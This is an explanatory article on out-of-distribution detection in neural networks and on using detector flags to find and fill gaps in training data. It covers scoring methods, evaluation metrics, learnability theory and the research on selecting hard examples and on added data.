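# Out-of-distribution detection as a guide to missing training data and data generation for neural networks

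## How an unfamiliar input can reveal missing training data

Out-of-distribution detection is a family of methods for recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a neural network's training data, such as a selfie uploaded to a classifier of food photographs. A detector computes an out-of-distribution score for each input and flags the input as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. The usual purpose is defensive. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a driving system that warns the driver and hands over control when it meets an object absent from its training.

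A flag can also reveal what the training set lacks. If a street-scene network keeps flagging images taken after dark, its training set probably contains few of them, and its developers can collect more. The closest established tradition is novelty detection, which Yang and colleagues describe as treating unfamiliar inputs as material for later learning rather than as errors or fraud. It is harder to establish whether the extra data make the network more reliable, because additional training data often help however they were chosen.

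A data gap here means a kind of input that the model must handle in use but that its training set lacks or barely contains. In statistics, "missing data" usually means blank values in existing records, such as a patient's file without a blood pressure reading. An analyst can count those blanks and often estimate them from the rest of the file, but a data gap leaves no blanks to count. For example, a million street images can have every label filled in and still include none taken after sunset, and a check for empty fields would not reveal the gap. Because the gap exists only relative to the inputs that the network will meet, it makes sense to look for it with a detector that runs on those inputs.

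### Why a network can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

One might expect the network's own hesitation to give the gap away. Often there is none. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training labels, so no probability is left for "none of these". The exponential in softmax also turns a modest lead in score into near certainty. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.993. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its chosen digit had an average probability of 91%.

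What the network learns to represent also matters, because a classifier is trained only to separate its own classes. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* describes a hypothetical classifier of jungle, desert and snow scenes that discards everything except average colour. Its internal representation of a white house would not distinguish the house from snow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a classifier of cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

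The geometry of ReLU networks can also make them overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others increases without limit, and the probability of its class tends to 1. This happens for almost every starting direction.

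Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues had to scale up noise by a median factor of 8.1 before a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles) reached 99.9% confidence, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. Their results on unscaled images are more relevant. The same network's highest class probability averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise images. An even spread over the ten classes would have given 0.1. Confidence did fall on unfamiliar inputs, though far less than it should have, and most detectors rely on that difference. A network can also be designed to avoid arbitrarily high confidence far from its training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural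 Networks* (2023) does this by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate as a ReLU network's input moves away from that data.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relation between an input $x$ and its correct label $y$, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, the correct label for a car is still "car" when it is photographed at night. Under semantic shift, classes appear that the training labels do not include. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle category, and its example of covariate shift is night-time use, where the categories are familiar but performance may drop. An image of an unknown vehicle in the dark can be far from the training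 data in both ways. Terms vary between papers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, classes the appearance of new classes as "concept/semantic shift", although elsewhere "concept shift" often means that the correct label for the same input has changed.

Under covariate shift, the right answer is already among the network's possible outputs, so training on new examples with the existing labels may be enough. But under semantic shift, none of the outputs is right, and someone has to decide what the labels should be before new examples can help.

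Most detection research aims to detect semantic shift, where an input belongs to a class absent from the training data. Detectors also respond to changes in the appearance of known classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading methods depend so heavily on appearance changes that they easily mistake altered images of known classes for unknown ones. This is a fault in a system that rejects every flagged image, because it discards images the classifier might have classified correctly. For a team looking for gaps in the training data, these flags can be useful, because the training set may lack images of known objects with that appearance.

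### Five scores

The formulas below all give larger values to more unfamiliar inputs; many papers reverse the sign. The oldest of these scores for neural classifiers uses the maximum softmax probability that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$u(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced it with a quantity called energy, which comes from the same logits:

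$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1, which makes the energy minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Ordinary training tends to lower the energy of training examples, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. A classifier with three classes shows how the two scores behave.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.00 |
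| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | −2.41 |
| (8, 7, 6) | 0.665 | −8.41 |
| (8, 8, 0) | 0.500 | −8.69 |

The input in the second row is less familiar than the first by both scores. The third row adds 6 to every logit in the second. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probability stays at 0.665, while the energy drops by 6. In the last row, two classes have equally high logits. This input is the least familiar of the four by its softmax score but the most familiar by its energy.

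Liu and colleagues show that, with $T = 1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. In the second row, −2.41 + 2 = −0.41, which is the logarithm of 0.665. Familiar inputs tend to have a lower energy, which lowers the softmax score, and a larger top logit, which raises it. For two real images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number, the softmax probabilities were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

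Other scores use the layer before the logits, whose output is a list of numbers called a feature vector, here $h(x)$. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

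$$D(x) = \min_c \,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the score, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they examined failed a statistical test of that assumption, and they dropped it. Their method scales every feature vector to length one, $z(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert_2$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example $z_{(k)}$:

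$$r_k(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$, so the score depends on whether fifty training examples lie near the input. One odd training image nearby therefore makes little difference.

The last score needs no classifier. An autoencoder consists of an encoder $e$, which compresses an input, and a decoder $g$, which tries to rebuild it. Its reconstruction error is

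$$R(x) = \lVert x - g(e(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

The assumption is that an autoencoder trained only on familiar inputs will reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives a simple example of how this can fail. If the autoencoder's layers add no constants, it reconstructs an all-black image with zero error, whether or not the training set contained anything like it.

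None of these scores directly measures whether an input belongs to the training distribution. Li and colleagues argue that feature-based scores measure whether the network's representation is unusual, while logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Either can be true of a familiar input and false of an unfamiliar one.

### Uncertainty that more data could remove

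The tied logits (8, 8, 0) in the table might come from a figure so distant that it could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Ten thousand more images of distant figures would not resolve this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. More data could remove epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that matters for finding gaps in the training data. The maximum softmax probability falls with both kinds, so it cannot distinguish between them.

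Disagreement within an ensemble comes closer. Developers train $M$ models, each on a different random resampling of the same training data, and compute how far their outputs $\hat{y}^{(m)}(x)$ spread around the average $\bar{y}(x)$:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert \hat{y}^{(m)}(x) - \bar{y}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

Training examples pull the models in an ensemble towards similar answers, so the models can diverge on inputs where examples are missing. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by acting in an environment, notes that such models often disagree more in regions with little training data. However, models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

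Active learning uses such estimates to choose which examples to label. In each round, the current model ranks a pool of unlabelled examples, people label the highest-ranked ones, and the developers retrain the model. Lee and colleagues name active learning as a possible application of their distance score. Active learning usually assumes that every example in the pool has a correct label among the known classes. This is not guaranteed for wild data, the unlabelled inputs that a system receives in use. Wild data mix familiar inputs with inputs that show covariate shift or semantic shift, and an active learner that selects examples only for uncertainty may use its labelling budget on hopelessly ambiguous images.

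### Two measures of a detector

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector ranks a random out-of-distribution input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose four familiar inputs have unfamiliarity scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, and two out-of-distribution inputs have scores of 4 and 6. Pairing each familiar input with each out-of-distribution input gives eight pairs. The out-of-distribution input scores higher in seven of them, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

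FPR95 describes one particular threshold. Set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs; FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it then also accepts. Lower is better. Sun and colleagues compared four of the scores above on a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, averaging over five outside collections of images:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 57.67% | 0.9086 |
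| Energy | 38.02% | 0.9305 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.94% | 0.8650 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 29.15% | 0.9455 |

Energy and Mahalanobis distance have nearly the same FPR95 but clearly different AUROCs, so one measure cannot replace the other. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 6% of the images from one scene dataset, iSUN, and 83.5% from another, Places365. A team that relied on it would easily find some gaps in the training data but miss others.

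Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are out-of-distribution, an energy detector with an FPR95 of 38% flags 62 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, or 495. Only about one in nine flagged inputs is therefore unfamiliar, although the detector's AUROC of 0.93 sounds excellent. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in their original paper that AUROC is a poor guide when the two groups differ greatly in size.

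Published figures can also depend on tuning with examples of the unfamiliar data, which a team looking for an unknown gap would not have. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) cut the FPR95 of the softmax score from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test by raising the temperature and slightly altering each input. They tuned both adjustments on 1,000 images held out from each out-of-distribution collection. By contrast, the threshold for the nearest-neighbour score can be set using only familiar data.

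### From flagged inputs to new training data

Detection becomes a guide to data collection when developers put it inside a loop.

1. They run the detector on wild data and keep the inputs whose scores pass the threshold.
2. They group the flagged inputs, by similarity of feature vectors or by records such as the hour, the place and the camera. One odd image is weak evidence, whereas two hundred from the same hour of the evening suggest a gap.
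3. People inspect a sample from each group and decide what it is.
4. For the groups that are real gaps, the developers obtain data. They may collect and label more real inputs, compute the correct answers where a simulation allows it, or generate labelled examples. (Synthetic outliers, generated inputs that teach a detector what to reject, serve another purpose.) Before any training they set part of the real cases aside for testing.
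5. They retrain the network on the old and the new data together, because training on the new data alone can erase what the network had learned before.
6. They test the new network on the held-out cases from the gap and again on the old test set. The first test measures whether the gap has closed, and the second whether the repair damaged anything.

For a new class there is sometimes a shortcut through the fifth step. Lee and colleagues leave the network as it is and use the Mahalanobis distance itself as the classifier, which assigns each input to the nearest class average. To add a class to an existing $C$ classes, they compute the average feature vector of the new examples and update the shared covariance:

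$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

This takes almost no resources, but it works only if the existing features already separate the new class from the old ones. The features of the jungle, desert and snow classifier would not help with white houses.

A good result in the sixth step doesn't show how much the detector contributed. Suppose that 1,000 flagged and newly labelled images raise accuracy on night scenes from 60% to 80%. For comparison, the developers would need to train a second network on 1,000 new images chosen at random. If that network reaches 78%, the additional data accounts for eighteen points of the improvement and the detector's guidance for only two. If it reaches only 62%, the guidance accounts for eighteen of the twenty points. Both networks must receive the same number of new examples, and ideally the labelling effort should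 be equal too, since sorting the flagged groups takes hours.

### Four meanings of a flag

The third step is easy to underrate. In a hypothetical batch of 100 street images, all flagged by the same detector at the same threshold, reviewers find the following.

| Images | What the reviewers find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | Cars and pedestrians at night | Labelled night examples, with the existing classes |
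| 21 | Electric scooters, absent from the labels | Perhaps a new class, with examples of it |
| 18 | A smear on one camera's lens | Clean or repair the camera |
| 15 | Ordinary daytime streets | None |

The scores do not sort the images into these rows, because a smeared lens and a dark street can both yield a high energy or a long distance to the nearest neighbour. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects on similar grounds to classifying inputs only as familiar or unfamiliar, because the risk and the right intervention differ between kinds of shift, even among covariate shifts.

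If a team skipped the inspection and labelled all 100 images with the existing classes, the 46 night scenes would help, but the scooters would have to be labelled "bicycle" or "pedestrian". This would teach the network a mistake that the developers may later have to undo. Whether scooters need their own class depends on what the system is for. A car that must predict how fast they move needs the distinction, while a system that counts parked cars probably doesn't. Training on the smeared images might make the network more tolerant of dirt, which could be useful if dirt is common, but wiping off the dirt would restore the view immediately. The last 15 images would add a little ordinary data, which random selection supplies anyway.

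The batch also contains only inputs that the detector flagged. If the network represents delivery robots in much the same way as prams, the detector will score them as familiar and the reviewers won't see any. The developers can estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses by inspecting a random sample of the inputs it accepted, though this means looking through many images with nothing wrong in them.

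## What theory says about detecting gaps and filling them

Collecting data wherever a detector raises flags makes sense only if four premises hold:

1. A high out-of-distribution score marks a region of inputs that the training set covers poorly.
2. The model makes more errors in that region than elsewhere.
3. Training on new examples from the region reduces those errors.
4. The new examples do not cause larger errors on other inputs.

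The method can fail at any of these points. A detector may flag ordinary images, or it may correctly flag night images that the network already classifies well. Theorists have mostly studied the premises one at a time, in models much simpler than a working network.

### When a detector can recognise a gap

A detector trained only on familiar inputs must separate them from inputs its training data never included. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, given more and more familiar data, approaches the lowest error its class of models allows in every situation in the set. No algorithm can do this for the set of all possible situations, unless the class of models is trivial.

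One obstacle to detection is overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a system knows bicycles but not electric scooters, and 10% of the bicycle images and 50% of the scooter images are distant blurs that look exactly alike. Let $\pi$ be the share of scooters among all inputs. A detector that accepts the blurs is wrong on $0.5\pi$ of all inputs, and one that rejects them is wrong on $0.1(1-\pi)$. Accepting is better only if scooters make up less than a sixth of the inputs. The training data contain no scooters, so developers cannot learn from them which choice is better, however many bicycle images they collect. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the developers know the share in advance.

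Data gaps often involve overlap, because a training set may contain a few examples of the kind of input it mostly lacks. "Unlearnable" means only that no method can guarantee the lowest possible error whatever the share of unfamiliar inputs. A detector might still rank most night images above most daytime ones.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for classes of models with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri show that removing this limit on the models does not help. In their counterexample, the right detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of familiar numbers leaves infinitely many candidates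 for the exception, so a detector that must avoid accepting it has to reject every number it has not seen, including most of the familiar ones. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is out-of-distribution, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in all such situations. When $\alpha$ is 1%, this bound is 0.99%, compared with an error of 1% for a detector that accepts everything.

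Detection is easier when every out-of-distribution input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an out-of-distribution input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples fill in the familiar region. The nearest-neighbour score works on much the same principle, and Fang and colleagues note that it also succeeds in this case if the inputs lie in a closed and bounded region. Garov and Chaudhuri's results under several assumptions are as follows.

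| Assumption | Learnable with enough data? | Can a team know in advance how much is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Separation by more than a known distance | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit within a known diameter |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how abruptly the density of familiar or of unfamiliar inputs changes | Yes | Only if the familiar inputs fit within a known diameter |
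| No overlap, and familiar inputs that occupy a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same convex region, with familiar inputs that also have a probability density | Yes | No |

The last column matters to a team with a fixed dataset. In the last row, for example, detection works once there is enough data, but the team has no general formula for checking whether its million images are enough.

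Fang and colleagues also find that, without overlap, a sufficiently large neural network can learn detection if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per channel, a number with 7,399 digits. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect that a network can learn detection from a training set of realistic size. In a later paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) adapt the theory to common evaluation metrics and again find both impossibility results and conditions under which detection can be learned.

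A more practical guarantee comes from *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2026), on detectors that compare images with text. Draw one familiar and one out-of-distribution input at random and subtract the second familiarity score from the first. If the difference has a positive average $\gamma$ and a variance $\nu$, then

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + \nu}$$

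If familiar inputs score as more familiar than unfamiliar ones by an average of two standard deviations, the AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 0.8, but a lead of one standard deviation guarantees only 0.5, which is chance. The bound holds whatever the shape of the two distributions. It does assume that familiar inputs score as more familiar on average, which a team looking for an unknown gap doesn't yet know.

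The theory therefore supports the first premise well for gaps far from the training data, but much less for nearby ones. In Fang and colleagues' example of a far gap, a detector trained on handwritten digits receives photographs of textures. They leave open when detection can succeed on inputs that resemble the training data in content or style. Their definitions cover only inputs from unseen classes. Garov and Chaudhuri do not use class labels, so their results also apply to covariate shift, such as night images of known objects.

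### How many flags come from a gap

As the earlier example of the energy detector showed, false flags can outnumber correct ones when gap inputs are rare. How far they do so depends on the size of the gap. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs come from a gap, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 80 of 575 flags, or 14%, are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of gap inputs, $t$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the share of other inputs that it wrongly flags,

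$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector gives very different results at other values of $\pi$. The last column shows the average number of gap inputs in a random sample the same size as the flagged set.

| Gap inputs among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Gap inputs in a random sample of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
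| 10 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 64% | 125 |

When 14% of the flags are real, reviewers spend most of their time on ordinary images, but they still see about fourteen times as many gap inputs as they would in a random sample. When gap inputs make up 10% of the stream, 64% of the flags are real, but reviewers see only 6.4 times as many gap inputs as in a random sample. The detector therefore improves most on random selection when gaps are rare, which is also when its flags are least reliable. If gaps are very rare, reviewers may still find too few examples to train on.

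Lowering the false-flag rate helps more than catching the remaining gap inputs. Catching all 100 gap inputs would raise the real share of flags only from 14% to 17%. To make half the flags real while still catching 80% of the gap inputs, the team would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.8%. The team cannot calculate the real share beforehand because it does not know $\pi$, but it can estimate that share by inspecting a random sample of the flags.

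### Unfamiliar inputs on which the model is right

A classifier that must choose one of its known classes is wrong by definition under semantic shift, but it may well be right under covariate shift. For example, a linear classifier might assign an input $x$ to one of two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$, while the correct label is the sign of $w_0^\top x$. Multiplying $x$ by 100 moves it far from the training data but changes neither sign, so the classifier is right about the distant input exactly when it was right about the original. Its errors all lie in the wedge between the learned boundary and the true one, which also contains inputs close to the training data.

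Theorists have tried to connect distance with error more generally. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) restates a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. When a model is trained on one distribution and used on another, its error on the second is at most the lowest achievable error there, plus a term that shrinks with more training data and a term that grows with the distance between the distributions. Because this is an upper limit, the error can be high when the distance is large, but it doesn't have to be.

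The bound also measures distance differently from a detector. It compares how often pairs of classifiers from the model class disagree on each distribution. If night changed only the brightness of an image, and every classifier in the class ignored brightness, the distance would be zero, even though a detector that responds to brightness would still flag every night image.

These results do not establish that the model makes mistakes on inputs with high scores. A team can check by labelling some of the flagged inputs. If the model is wrong on 20 of 50 randomly chosen flagged night images, its error rate on all flagged night images is probably between about 26% and 54%. That range is narrow enough to tell a serious weakness from a harmless change in appearance.

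### Which new examples reduce the error

Classical learning theory most firmly supports the premise that new examples help within the gap. Labelled night images, for example, are ordinary training data for classifying night images. In the standard bounds, the excess error over the best available model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The bounds assume that the labels are correct and that the examples represent the gap as it occurs in use. Flagged inputs may not represent it, because a detector that catches 80% of a gap supplies no examples of the other 20%.

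These bounds do not show that a detector should choose the examples. A theoretical case for choosing them comes from Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, who generate training images on which the current classifier is uncertain. Besides their experiments, they analyse a linear classifier with $d$-dimensional Gaussian inputs and noise-free labels $y = \text{sign}(w_0^\top x)$. From a pool of $n$ examples they keep only the hard ones, which lie within a distance $\xi$ of the boundary of a selecting classifier $w_s$. The trained classifier is

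$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, \frac{(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad q_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |w_s^\top x_i| \le \xi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_s$ has length one, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training penalises large weights. The analysis lets $d$ and $n$ grow at a fixed ratio, so chance correlations between input dimensions persist, whereas they would average out if $d$ were fixed and only $n$ grew. Random matrix theory makes it possible to calculate their effect. The test error depends on the ratio $d/n$, on $\lambda$, on the share of examples kept, on how closely $w_s$ matches $w_0$, and on three averages that describe the selection rule. In the paper's example with 512 dimensions, a classifier trained on the hardest examples reaches the same accuracy with fewer examples. Beyond a certain point,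 stricter selection makes the classifier worse. The selecting classifier also needs regular updates, because examples that were hard for it may become easy for the classifier in training.

The error formula, $\Phi\big(-m_0/\sqrt{\nu_0 - m_0^2}\big)$, is only approximate. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $m_0$ and $\nu_0$ are the average and the average square of $y\,x^\top\hat w$ over test inputs. The formula treats $y\,x^\top\hat w$ as normally distributed, which it is not when the labels are noise-free, so it predicts an error of about 9% even for a perfect classifier. For Gaussian inputs, the exact error is the angle between $\hat w$ and $w_0$ divided by 180°, so an angle of 18° means an error of 10%. Since both expressions rise with the angle, the approximation does not change which selection rule gives the lowest error.

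The assumptions matter more for gap-filling because training and test inputs come from the same distribution, so the theoretical setup has no data gap. "Hard" examples are those close to a decision boundary, where the maximum softmax probability is low, and they can lie in the middle of the training data. The result supports choosing uncertain examples within a region the data already cover, but it does not show that examples far from the training data are more useful.

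*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) narrows the claim further by allowing the source of the training labels to be wrong. It proves that, when data are abundant and a fixed share of examples is kept, keeping the hardest is best if both the labels and the classifier that selects the examples are nearly perfect, but keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor and the selecting classifier is excellent. The paper also compares four situations, with few or many examples and with good or poor labels. Training on everything gives the lowest error except when examples are plentiful and the labels are good, in which case a small set of hard examples does. A newly discovered gap usually offers few examples, and their labels may be poor if the old model provides them.

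*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) gives the most striking result in favour of hard examples, though also the most restricted. When the number of examples $P$ is much larger than the number of dimensions $N$, training with squared loss on all the examples gives an error that falls in proportion to $\sqrt{N/P}$. Training on only the $2N$ hardest gives an error that falls in proportion to $N/P$. With 40 dimensions and 4,000 examples, only 80 examples are kept, and the two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01 (the actual errors also depend on constants). The comparison assumes perfect labels and a selecting classifier that already has the true boundary, which is what training is supposed to find. The slower rate, $\sqrt{N/P}$, is typical of losses such as squared error. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, so they may gain less from keeping only hard examples. When examples are scarce relative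 to dimensions, Dohmatob finds it best to keep a share of the easiest, or to keep everything if the selecting classifier is poorly aligned.

All three papers share an author, Dohmatob, and use closely related linear models, so they are better read as successive refinements of one argument than as independent confirmation of it.

### Why added data can help and then harm

New examples from a gap are out-of-distribution for the original task. De Silva and colleagues show that the same kind of out-of-distribution data can help or harm that task, depending on the amount.

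Their simplest example has one-dimensional inputs and two classes with averages $-\mu$ and $\mu$. The classifier places its threshold midway between the two class averages in the training data, and the best threshold is 0. Now add $m$ examples from a distribution shifted by $\Delta$ to the $n$ original ones. If each class has a standard deviation of 1, the expected squared error of the threshold $\hat c$ is

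$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c^2] = \left(\frac{m\Delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n+m}$$

The first term is the squared bias, since the shifted examples pull the threshold towards $\Delta$. The second is the variance, which falls as the training set grows. With $n = 100$, $\mu = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.16$, which matches one of their cases after rescaling, their formulas give these values:

| Shifted examples added | Squared bias | Variance | Sum | Error rate on the original task |
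|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 30.94% |
| 25 | 0.0010 | 0.0080 | 0.0090 | 30.93% |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0050 | 0.0114 | 30.95% |
| 400 | 0.0164 | 0.0020 | 0.0184 | 31.01% |

The first few added examples reduce the variance more than they increase the bias. Setting the sum equal to its starting value of $1/n$ gives a break-even point of $m = n/(n\Delta^2 - 1)$, or 64 added examples here. If $n\Delta^2$ is below 1, which here means 39 or fewer original examples, any number of shifted examples improves the threshold. Imperfectly matched data therefore helps more when the training set is small. The effect on the error rate is less than a tenth of a percentage point here, so the example proves that the reversal can happen but not that it is large.

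The example also differs from covariate shift. An input of 0.1 is more likely to belong to the upper class in the original data but to the lower class in the shifted data, so no single threshold suits both. Under covariate shift the labels do not conflict in this way, so a flexible network could in principle learn to classify both day and night images correctly.

De Silva and colleagues nevertheless found the reversal in neural networks when the labels stayed correct. They trained a network to distinguish birds from cats and added rotated images of both. Adding more images with small rotations kept reducing the error on upright images. With larger rotations, the error fell and then rose as more images were added, and at 60° and 135°, twenty rotated images for every upright one gave a higher error than a smaller number did. Strong blur had a similar effect on a network trained to distinguish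 frogs from horses. When they added ImageNet photographs to the training data for CIFAR-10, however, the error on CIFAR-10 kept falling, though more slowly than with additional CIFAR-10 images. With many original examples, the initial benefit shrank or vanished, and in some cases the added data increased the error from the start. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues does not predict the reversal in the one-dimensional example.

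The harm is avoidable if the developers know which examples are new. They can then minimise a weighted loss,

$$\alpha\, \hat e_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat e_{\text{new}}$$

where each $\hat e$ is the average loss on one group and $\alpha$ is chosen on held-out examples of the original task. In De Silva and colleagues' experiments, a well-chosen $\alpha$ removed the rise in error. The best value was often close to 1 but never exactly 1, so even very different data were slightly useful. Data augmentation, pre-training and tuning of the training settings did not prevent the rise when the training procedure treated all examples alike. De Silva and colleagues regard their remedy as impractical for most datasets, because nobody knows which examples are out-of-distribution. A team that fills a gap deliberately does know, since it has just collected the new examples, and it can keep its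 old test set for choosing $\alpha$.

This weight protects the original task, but the team also wants fewer errors in the gap, so it has to balance the two. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 inputs come from the gap, and that retraining cuts the error rate on them from 40% to 20%, which prevents 20 errors. If the error rate on the other 9,900 inputs rises by 0.2 percentage points, that adds about 20 errors, and the total stays roughly the same. The repair is then worthwhile only if an error in the gap does more harm than an error elsewhere, as it might if the gap consists of pedestrians at night.

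## Experiments on whether detectors find real data gaps

Before retraining a model, a team can check whether the inputs that a detector scores highly are ones the training set lacks, and whether the model gets them wrong. Most experiments on these questions use image classifiers and images whose origin the researchers know, so they can count how often the detector is right or wrong.

Li and colleagues report the most sceptical results. They conclude that no new scoring formula can make unusual features or uncertain labels a reliable sign that an input comes from a different distribution. The conference version, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, but much of their argument relies on experiments.

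### When the network cannot tell new from old

In the simplest of these experiments, Li and colleagues trained a small network on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it images of dogs. Dogs share the features that separate cats from vehicles, so their feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. A developer who looked through the highest-scoring images would find hardly more dogs than in a random sample, even though the network misclassifies every dog. Scores based on logits have the same problem, because the network computes its logits from the same features.

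A network trained on three classes is unlikely to learn much about animals, so this is close to a worst case. To see what larger networks learn, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle, since a real detector has no examples of the unfamiliar images it must find. The unfamiliar images were textures, photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist website, and photographs from *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), which covers 637 classes outside ImageNet-1K.

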